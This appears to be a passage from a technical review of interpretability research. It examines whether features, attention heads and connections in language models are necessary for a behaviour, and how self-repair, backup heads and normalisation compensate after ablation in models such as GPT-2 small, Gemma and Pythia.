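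Two other works make stronger claims about redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing two related features together had 0.74 times the effect expected from adding their separate effects, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. The paper interprets this to mean that the features carry redundant copies of the same information. But in the two-feature example, the ratio is below 1 when both features are necessary. Removing either one lowers L by 4, and removing both also lowers it by 4, so the ratio is 0.5. If either feature were enough on its own, removing both would have a larger effect than the separate removals combined. The Geneformer features may well overlap in what they influence, but the ratios are not evidence that one can substitute for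 another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that overdetermination is widespread in neural networks and is the main reason causal methods can support several incompatible explanations of one behaviour. Its main example is a network whose other pathways compensate after an ablation, which Mueller classes as preemption. There is therefore better evidence for backup pathways than for causes that are each sufficient and active at the same time.

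### Four choices behind "necessary"

Whether a feature counts as necessary depends on the outcome researchers measure, the inputs they use, the value they replace the feature with, and what they hold fixed.

The choice of outcome can change the verdict even when nothing else about the experiment does. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the share of performance that a model loses when researchers ablate a component:

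necessity = 1 − (average performance after ablation ÷ average performance before)

In the additive example, removing A lowers L from 3 to 1. A therefore scores 0.67 if performance means the logit difference, but 0 if it means accuracy, because the answer is still right. A continuous measure shows how much a feature contributes, so a feature can score high even when the model would give the same answer without it.

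Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploratory work. An all-or-nothing measure can miss a substantial contributor that does not push the answer over the threshold, or attribute the whole effect to the one that does. Probabilities can make equal contributions look unequal. In the additive example, both features contribute the same amount to L, but removing one lowers the probability of "Mary" (against "Tom") by 22 percentage points, and then removing the other lowers it by 46. The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can raise the score for the right answer relative to the wrong one.

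A patch can only test what differs between two prompts. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "The Louvre is in", which shows where the model processes the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where it represents the language. A component that has the same value on both prompts will seem to have no effect, even if the model could not answer without it.

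A narrow set of inputs can also make different features look interchangeable. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model predict country names. Either neuron might look dispensable on questions that contain both kinds of term, but the geographical neuron might be necessary on a question with only geographical terms.

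The effect of the replacement value is clearest in another experiment by Yavuz, in which Qwen3-0.6B chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The neurons were nearly constant across questions, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5. The model relies on these neurons being at their usual level, but the experiment gives no evidence that they carry information about the specific question.

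*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how researchers find circuits, warns that zero ablation can put a network into a state far from any it normally enters, so that the damage has little to do with the component's role. But zeroing is not wrong in every experiment. Yavuz had used it to select a group of neurons for the two-step questions, and replacing those neurons' values with values from an unrelated question did about as much damage as setting them to zero.

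In the backup example, the result depends on what stays fixed after the edit, since L is 2 if B can respond and −2 if it cannot. An ordinary ablation lets every later component respond. In *path patching*, researchers let the edit reach only one chosen component, which tests a direct connection. Some tools have such a restriction built in. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, which maps how features influence one another on a single prompt. It holds attention patterns fixed to isolate direct influences, so it leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

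### Can an intervention establish necessity?

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching experiments do not establish necessity, in a case study they title "Sufficient ≠ Necessary". As they describe it, a typical experiment changes a set of components S and compares two averages over many prompts:

E[p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)]

A claim of necessity concerns one prompt, x₀, and what the output would have been on that prompt without S:

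y(x₀, with h_S set to 0) ≠ y(x₀)

The "sufficient" in their title means that the intervention is enough to shift the output on average, not that the presence of S is enough to bring about the behaviour. If the intervention removes S, the result can be evidence about whether S is necessary.

The average effect of removing a feature can't settle whether the model's response to a particular prompt depended on that feature. Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts it is given, and removing a feature reverses its response to every prompt. The average refusal rate stays the same, although every response depended on the feature. If the average does change, the output must have changed on at least one prompt, but we can't tell which from the average alone.

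To calculate the average, however, researchers have to run the model on each prompt with and without S. If they keep the separate results, they already have the comparison used in the second formula. In medicine, by contrast, a counterfactual claim about a patient depends on a model of background factors, such as the patient's constitution, that doctors can only partly infer.

For a neural network, the background is known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a definition of a deterministic causal model in which each hidden variable v is a function of its parents (the variables that feed into it) and the input u:

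v = f(parents of v, u)

The value of u determines every activation. If a researcher edits one activation and recomputes the rest with the same u, the result is what the network would have done on that input with that edit. Mueller likewise says that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks. If researchers sample the model's words at random from its predicted probabilities, they can compare those probabilities with and without the edit, or use the same random numbers in both runs.

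Joshi and colleagues' argument therefore applies to averaged results, but it does not rule out establishing necessity by intervention. They say that a claim of necessity requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. The network itself can serve as that model, since it determines how every later component responds to an edit, but researchers still have to decide whether to let those components respond. In the earlier backup example, the model would still have said "Mary" without A if B could respond, but not if B had stayed at 0. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching amounts to a true counterfactual in a transformer, and they regard testing both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing that gap.

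Rerunning a model does not always give exactly the same result either. Yavuz repeated some measurements in the low-precision arithmetic that many models use, changing the number of inputs processed at once and not reusing stored intermediate results. The largest discrepancy for each model was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits. If a feature's effect on a prompt is smaller than that, a single comparison cannot show whether the feature made a difference.

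Even an exact rerun of the model shows only the effect of the specific edit that researchers made. For example, removing latent 11,898 from Gemma 2 2B does not show what the model would do if it had no sign at all that an entity was unfamiliar.

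## How often does behaviour survive the loss of a feature that contributes to it?

A feature can in principle contribute to a behaviour that would continue without it, but how often this happens in trained networks has to be measured. In five preprints from May to July 2026, researchers removed features or connections from language models and measured how much of the behaviour remained. All the models are small by current standards, with at most 9 billion parameters.

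### Features for names

Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the activations of GPT-2 small at layer 9, using the last token of 2,000 sentences like the one about Mary and Tom. The sentences used 16 names, and each name had at least one latent that was much more active when the name was the right answer than when it was the repeated name. Munigety then removed each of the ten most selective latents, each for a different name, and tested the model on new sentences. These tests produced the average drop of 0.67 in the logit difference mentioned earlier. In a separate measurement, the drop ranged from 0.30 for the "Eve" latent to 1.16 for the "Jane" latent.

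Removing several latents together had little effect. The average logit difference over all sentences fell from 3.71 to 3.32 with ten latents removed, and was 3.33 with fifteen removed. The share of right answers fell from 100% to 98.4% when the first latent was removed and then stayed there, which would match one wrong answer in 64.

Simple addition explains how both results can hold, since a sentence loses at most the one latent for its own answer. If all 16 names are the answer equally often, removing ten latents should lower the average over all sentences by

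(10 ÷ 16) × 0.67 ≈ 0.42

The measured drop was 0.39. In sentences that do lose their latent, a margin of about 3 logits typically remains, which is more than enough for the model to give the right answer.

Munigety takes the result as evidence that GPT-2 has redundant pathways for this task. But the numbers are equally consistent with many small contributions that add up but cannot replace one another. To test for redundancy, a researcher would have to remove everything that supports "Mary" from sentences whose answer is "Mary".

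The size of a feature's contribution also depended on the wording. When Munigety changed the sentences to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to", the model still solved the task and all ten latents were still strongly active. But removing a latent lowered the logit difference by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 for the original wording in the same test. For the "Sid" latent, the drop was 0.08 instead of 0.85. A latent can therefore respond to the same name in both wordings but contribute almost nothing in one of them.

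The most selective latents did not have the largest effects either. The "Sid" latent was 321 times more active when Sid was the answer than when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it had one of the smallest effects. Removing the "Jane" latent, which had a ratio of only 19, had the largest effect. Across the ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, although with so few latents this could be chance. The study has one author and covers one small model and one task. It also reports no comparison with randomly chosen latents, though this is partly offset by the finding that removing the latents did not affect sentences about other names.

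### Features for single words

Cho and colleagues tested far more features, in eight combinations of model and SAE. They ran each model on 4,096 passages of web text, removed features that each respond to a single word, and measured how much that word's score as the next token changed wherever the feature was active. For comparison, they removed random features of similar strength from the same SAE. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the single-word features lowered the score significantly more than removing the random ones.

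The study calls this result "necessity", but by this report's definitions it shows contribution. The passages have no correct answer that the model could stop giving, and many of the effects were small. Removing a latent for a number lowered the score by 0.52 logits on average, compared with 0.22 for function words such as "the" and 0.06 for ordinary nouns. Only 13% of the noun latents changed the score by more than 0.1 logits when removed. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope SAEs, the average effect was also larger in later layers, at 0.26 logits in the last quarter of the layers compared with 0.02 in the first.

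Cho and colleagues also measured what they call *recovery*. They applied the model's final output step to the activations at the edited layer, as if no further layers followed, and ranked all the words by their scores. A latent counts as recovered if its word's average rank after the removal is no worse than twice its earlier rank, with some allowance for words near the top. For example, a latent whose word ranked 10th still counts as recovered if the word falls to 20th.

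| Model | SAE family | Layers where removal had more effect than the control | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | res-jb | 1 of 1 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
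| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The name "recovery" is misleading, because it is measured at the edited layer, before later components can respond. It measures how strongly the rest of the activations at that layer support the word. A high value can mean that other features support the word too, or that the removed latent added little. The second explanation seems likely for GemmaScope on Gemma 3 1B, where removal lowered the score by only 0.04 logits on average even in the last quarter of the layers. It is less convincing for Llama, where about 70% of the latents changed the score by more than 0.1.

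According to the paper's abstract, the SAE families differ in this way on the same base model. But the LlamaScope results come only from Llama and DeepSeek models, and the other families' results come from GPT-2 and Gemma models, so the model changes along with the SAE. Gemma 3 1B provides better evidence, because recovery on that model was 91% with one family and 68% with another. The choice of SAE can therefore affect whether a feature looks dispensable, even when the activations are the same.

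The cause of the difference is unclear. GemmaScope gives each latent its own threshold, while BatchTopK keeps only the most active latents. On 627 matched words, removing BatchTopK latents had more effect than removing GemmaScope ones. But when Cho and colleagues compared two SAEs that differed only in how they select active latents, the one with thresholds showed the larger effects. So the selection rule alone does not explain the gap. Other possible causes are the training data, the number of latents and other training choices.

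### One unit and its direction

In both of these studies, the features come from an SAE. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, instead built readable units into the model itself. The model has 125 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small, and a quarter of each MLP's parameter budget goes to units with an explicit logical form. Each unit computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs two products:

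A·B ("A and B")

A·(1 − B) ("A and not B")

One unit in the first layer is active on frequent tokens such as commas and "the", and separates function words from content words. Removing its output changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a change of 0.001 nats alters p by about 0.1%.

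Oskin then removed the direction for the same distinction from the first layer's output, which takes away the contributions of all units that write to it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size, and the damage was 1.6 times as great at function words. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so that no single unit is necessary even though the model uses the feature. (Whether the unit or the direction is the better thing to call a feature is a separate question.)

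The first result is an amount of loss and the second is a ratio, so they do not show how much more the direction matters than the unit. Removing a random direction from a stream of 768 numbers may barely raise the loss. If it raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, for example, removing the function-word direction would raise it by about 0.015 nats, which is more than removing the unit does but still small.

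Removing all the logical units from this model's first layer raised the loss by 2.23 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a ninth of its previous value. Removing them from any one deeper layer had little effect. The increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5 nats across all twelve layers, but removing them from every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats. We would expect this larger combined increase if layers can partly compensate for one another. It is not specific to the logical units, however, since removing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units from each layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

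### Groups of features that a task depends on

Hoang and colleagues found small groups of latents whose removal does destroy a behaviour. They gave Gemma 2 2B four tasks in which the prompt itself supplies the rule:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a sequence
- giving the label that the prompt attaches to certain words
- completing a rule about invented categories
- translating a word after a few examples

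They used only questions that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For three types of SAE at layer 12, they selected latents that were active at the last token of at least 90% of a task's prompts, across many versions of the prompt. They then removed all of them at that token. As a control, they removed 20 other sets of the same size, with latents that were active about as often and as strongly. The table gives the number of latents removed, the accuracy afterwards and, in brackets, the average accuracy in the control.

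| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 latents: 96% (98%) | 5 latents: 65% (96%) | 4 latents: 64% (96%) |
| Labels | 25 latents: 77% (93%) | 9 latents: 18% (94%) | 14 latents: 20% (95%) |
| Rules | 78 latents: 71% (94%) | 22 latents: 47% (96%) | 20 latents: 18% (92%) |
| Translation | 27 latents: 90% (99%) | 14 latents: 73% (98%) | 16 latents: 66% (98%) |

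Accuracy fell further than in the control in all twelve combinations, but by widely varying amounts. Removing nine TopK latents nearly abolished performance on the label task, while removing 25 ReLU latents left it mostly intact. The ReLU SAE may spread the same information over more latents, including some that the selection missed. Hoang and colleagues removed each group as a whole, so the results do not show how many of its latents the model could have done without. They say that the latents need not be individually necessary.

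The latents' function is also uncertain. The selection favours latents that are active whatever the answer is. Most of the selected latents are specific to one task, but a few recur across several. The reported overlap between the TopK groups for copying and labels implies that four of the five copying latents are also among the nine label latents. Hoang and colleagues suggest that these shared latents support learning from the prompt in general. But they might do something simpler that all these tasks need, such as marking that an answer is due.

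Refusal depends heavily on a single direction. Earlier work found that suppressing one direction can disable refusal in chat models, and Che and Li also measured a large drop in refusal when they removed such a direction at every layer and token. Munigety suggests that such features are bottlenecks because the model has not encoded them redundantly, and expects partial contributors, like the name latents, to be typical in large models. That expectation is a hypothesis, since an experiment on one task in GPT-2 small can't show what is typical in large models.

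### A search for a backup

The strongest evidence against easy replacement concerns connections between components, not features. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how GPT-2 small and three larger models choose between words for people and words for things. The larger models had 3 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, one from each. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. For each sentence, they measured the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things and events.

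They kept the sentence pairs that each model handled correctly, slightly under half, and ranked the model's connections by their estimated effect on this measure. They then replaced the first sentence's activity on the 20 highest-ranked connections with the second sentence's activity. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 2% and 11%, depending on the model. Doing the same with other sets of 20 connections from further down the ranking, including 100 random sets for each model, never brought accuracy below 80%.

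Punzo and colleagues then looked for a backup circuit by deleting the 20 connections and repeating the search in the rest of the network. The best circuit they found restored 2% to 6% of the difference between the two sentences. When they deleted the whole original circuit of 1,342 to 16,806 connections, the best replacement restored less than 0.05%. They conclude that there is no compact backup for this behaviour, at least none that their method can find. They do not rule out a backup that appears with other kinds of sentences or another measure, or one that involves many more connections.

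The second search adds little to the first experiment, where the model kept only 1% to 6% of the difference even with all the other connections in place. A smaller circuit made from those connections was unlikely to do much better.

The replacement values also make the test severe. They come from a sentence that calls for a thing, so the edit removes the signal that the original sentence calls for a person and adds a false signal in its place. A backup would have had to outweigh the false signal as well as replace the missing one. If the edit had only removed the signal, we would expect accuracy closer to chance than to zero.

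The location of the connections also matters. One of the highest-ranked runs from the input to the first MLP, where the distinction between the two kinds of verb is already visible. An edit there can pass wrong information to every later pathway that relies on the verb, including any backups. The 20 connections are necessary for the behaviour under this edit, but later layers may still have more than one way of using their input.

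### Comparing the studies

Removing a single SAE latent or built-in unit did not abolish a behaviour in any of these experiments. The large failures came from removing a group of latents, a whole block of units, a set of connections, or a direction throughout the model. The size of the edit doesn't fully explain these failures, because Hoang and colleagues and Punzo and colleagues both did much less damage when they removed other sets of the same size. But neither study reports the effect of removing each member of a destructive set alone, so it is unknown whether those members are individually dispensable like the name latents.

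The figures can't be combined into a rate because the studies variously report accuracy, a logit difference, a word's rank at one layer, or the loss on ordinary text. Even on the same scale, effects of the same size can have different consequences. A drop of 0.67 logits rarely changes the answer in the name task, where the average margin is 3.7. In the animacy study, some sentence pairs had margins below 0.25 logits, so the same drop would reverse the model's preference on at least one sentence in each of those pairs.

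The way researchers chose features also makes it hard to estimate how often behaviour survives. They picked latents that were highly selective, tied to one word, or active on nearly every prompt; units that were easy to interpret; or connections with the largest estimated effects. These choices could make features look more or less dispensable than usual. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to sample from all the features that contribute to a range of behaviours, remove them one at a time, and count how often the behaviour continues.

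## Why does the behaviour survive?

Suppose removing component A lowers a model's logit difference from 4 to 3. This result has at least four possible explanations, and each implies a different contribution from A in the unaltered run.

| Explanation | Unaltered run (total 4) | After removing A (total 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel contributors | A adds 1, others add 3 | Others still add 3 |
| Dormant backup | A adds 4, the backup adds nothing | The backup adds 3 |
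| Standing opposition | A adds 3, others add 3, an opponent subtracts 2 | Others still add 3, the opponent subtracts nothing |
| Artefact of the replacement | A adds 4 | The value put in A's place adds 3 |

If the other contributors work in parallel, the drop of 1 is what A was adding. If a dormant backup took over, A was producing the whole effect before the ablation, and the drop understates its contribution because the backup replaced most of it. If a later component partly cancels A's signal, A was adding 3 and that component was subtracting 2 in response, so removing A lowers the total by only 1. If the replacement value still carries A's signal, the ablation didn't fully remove A's contribution, so the drop shows little about its size.

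*Self-repair* occurs when later components change in ways that restore part of an effect lost to ablation. Backup components can become active, or components that normally counteract the effect can weaken. The first detailed study of a circuit in a language model found signs of both.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Working backwards from the output with path patching, they arrived at a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Its main steps are:

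- Heads at the second "Tom" detect that the name has occurred before and pass on its earlier position.
- Four heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "Tom".
- Three *name movers* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two other heads, the *negative name movers*, also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads limit the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake.

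To check for duplicates, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over sentences that contain three different names and so have no single right answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now contributed more to the answer, and the researchers labelled eight of them *backup name movers*. Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the knockout. Both negative name movers opposed the answer less than before, and one began to support it.

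A follow-up study, *Copy Suppression* (2023), helps explain the second change. It replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers. The negative heads then attended about equally to both names, so their suppression of "Mary" depends on the signal that the knockout removes.

Wang and colleagues also proposed three tests for a circuit C within the whole model M. They write F for the average logit difference when only the named parts stay active.

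*Faithfulness* measures how close the circuit's score, F(C), is to the full model's, F(M). The circuit scored 87% of the model's 3.56. But a smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads did about as well, so this test cannot detect missing backup heads.

*Completeness* asks whether the circuit and the model still match after both lose the same heads K:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

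The smaller circuit fails the test when the name movers are removed from both it and the model, because the model has backup heads that the smaller circuit lacks. The full circuit passed when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, so the account is still incomplete.

A head meets the *minimality* criterion if removing it makes a difference once some other set of heads has been removed. Every head met the criterion, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

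None of these tests requires a head to be necessary in the intact model. That is reasonable for heads that share the work, but a head that does nothing until others fail can also pass the minimality test. Such a head played no part in producing the model's answer in the unaltered run.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case.

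A study of 1,209 factual prompts measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds straight to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and later layers can respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and layers, although we might expect it to be larger because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

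In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, and some later MLPs that had been lowering the preferred answer's score now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. Compensation was also roughly proportional to the removed layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

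McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate the two responses. An output y is the sum of x, which normally equals the input u, and a later response f:

y = x + f

Erasure: f = −x

Self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, but y stays at 0 with erasure and at u with self-repair. Erasure can therefore explain why a removal has little effect, but not why a behaviour continues. For the behaviour to continue, something else must support it, or the opposing component must change sign, as one of the negative name movers did.

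### Normalisation and erasing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text. They replaced the output of individual attention heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head was adding 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in many later heads, mostly on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. The paper concluded that self-repair probably has no single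 explanation.

Part of it comes from *normalisation*. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens it, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

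For example, if the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is a gain of 0.30 and the second is a loss of 0.51. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100%. The effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia 160M, zero ablation reduced the divisor on every token, while values taken from other text reduced it on 91% of tokens. The compensation from normalisation is therefore partly an artefact of the edit, and Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent repairs may be too.

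They traced another part to a few neurons in the last MLP. In many cases, the neuron that repaired the most had been lowering the correct token's score, and it lowered the score less after the head was removed. On over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama 7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of tokens.

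Rushing and Nanda also suggest why backup heads might exist even if they did not develop to replace missing ones. Each layer may make whatever changes the draft answer in the residual stream still needs. Later heads would then copy the name only when an earlier head had not, for example because it had been removed. In support, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text. These heads also start copying names on the indirect-object task when they receive the input that the name movers normally get. As evidence against the idea, the model does not seem to compensate when heads that continue repeated sequences are removed, though Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal.

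### Removal as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu challenge the conclusion that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the components that seem to repair a loss were already responding to the removed signal in the unaltered run. Removing the signal gives only one point on the response curve, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the signal. They therefore varied the size of the intervention.

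In one study, researchers asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the researchers identified a *core* of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

If a core neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

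a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

The dose λ is 1 when the neuron keeps its own value, −1 when it takes its partner's value, and 0 when it is at the midpoint between the two, where it carries no information about the verdict.

An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter does not choose the size of the dose. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and pushes the neuron beyond its value on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal for "false".

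At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later neuron or direction r contributed to the verdict. To do so, they gave r the value it would have on the partner statement, with the partner's core neuron dosed in the same way, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They found that r's contribution approximately follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how r's contribution depends on the core's signal. r is a *relay* if γ is positive and a *counterweight* if γ is negative. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The directions were selected for raising or lowering the scores of words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other directions.

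One neuron in Gemma 2 9B shows the pattern. In the unaltered run, it lowered the model's preference for the right verdict by 2.1. This effect shrank as the dose moved away from 1, and at a large enough dose the neuron raised the preference instead.

The evidence for the straight line is fairly good between −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to three doses, and it predicted the contributions at two further doses to within about 9% of each direction's range. Beyond −1 the response levels off. But the fits use averages over several hundred statement pairs, and a component that switches on at a different dose for each pair could also produce an almost straight average.

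The models' weights also support the account. A later direction's slope tended to be steeper when its input weights more closely matched the core neuron's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But the match predicted the direction's contribution in the unaltered run about as well, so the relationship is not specific to the slope. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because changing one or two neurons within their usual range alters the length of the stream less than replacing a whole head does.

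### Were the backups dormant?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the indirect-object circuit. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes. They conclude that the backup reported in 2022 is the release of a coupling that was already active.

But a head with a negative slope may not have opposed the answer in the unaltered run, where λ is 1 and the contribution is own + γ. Suppose γ is −1. If own is 0, the head contributes −1 in the unaltered run and 0 once the signal is gone, which is standing opposition. If own is 1, its contribution rises from 0 to 1, like a dormant backup's. If own is 2, its contribution rises from 1 to 2, so it was a parallel contributor that grew stronger. All three count as counterweights under the definition.

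The dose law is therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but not against a backup that was inactive before the removal. The weights always contain the rule for how a backup responds, even on prompts where the backup does nothing. To know what produced the answer, we need the contribution at λ = 1. Several directions in the true-or-false task opposed the right verdict at that dose. For the heads in GPT-2 small, measuring them before and after the removal gives better evidence.

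In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a method for finding backup heads. They measure how much removing a head changes the model's predictions, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already removed. The heads whose effect grows the most are the likely backups. The method ranks a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method did no better than chance, so the result is specific to the name movers.

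As a group, the backups seem to have contributed in parallel with the name movers before the removal and more strongly after it, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Before the removal, the eight backups together added 0.57 directly to the logit difference, out of a total of 2.57. After it, they added 1.68, and the total fell only to 2.29. Some of the backups may still have been inactive individually before the removal. Their combined contribution grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers, which fits a proportional response better than a switch.

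Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does protect the behaviour. The backups kept about 80% of their growth when the normalisation divisors stayed fixed, so the response is not an artefact of normalisation. But with the backups held, the average logit difference was still about 1.7 in favour of the right name. The backups' response explains why the logit difference fell so little, but the model would usually have given the right answer without it.

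The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve cases covering other groups of heads and other prompts, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### How much does each response restore?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different responses in a single experiment. They removed *retrieval heads*, which find the right name and raise its score, and split the result into

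loss in logit difference = direct contribution removed − weaker suppression − backup response − normalisation

Weaker suppression means that heads like GPT-2 small's negative name movers reduce the answer's logit by less. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, including the remaining retrieval heads, so it covers components that were already contributing in parallel and now contribute more, as well as true backups. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the network made up for 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, the backup response for 0.51 and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

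They also removed a similar direct contribution from six Pythia models and held the responding heads at their original outputs. The table gives the loss in logit difference. A negative loss means the model favoured the right name more than before.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss, heads free to respond | Loss, main backups held | Loss, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
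| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, the loss stays near zero when only the backups are held and rises once the suppressors are held too, so weaker suppression accounts for much of the protection. In the 2.8B and 12B models, holding the backups alone raises the loss more than adding the suppressors does. Gupta and colleagues do not discuss the dose study. Their results count against treating all self-repair as released opposition, but are compatible with the broader claim that one law describes both kinds of response.

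The three larger models also made up for less of the damage than the three smaller ones. This suggests that findings about self-repair in models the size of GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger ones. However, the comparison covers only one task and one family of models.

In all six models, most of the logit difference remains even when neither kind of head can respond. The unaltered models favour the right name by about 4 to 5 logits, and the largest loss in the table is 1.77. The removed heads directly supplied only about a fifth of the total, so the model still gives the right answer mainly because the rest of the network already supported it.

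These experiments mostly concern heads, layers and neurons, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect. Munigety's name latents in GPT-2 small appear to contribute in parallel, but later layers could still compensate for their removal. The measured drop in the logit difference is therefore the effect left after any such compensation. Comparing that drop with each latent's direct effect, as Rushing and Nanda did for heads, would show whether the latents were contributing more than the ablation suggests.

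## Can something explain an effect that would have happened anyway?

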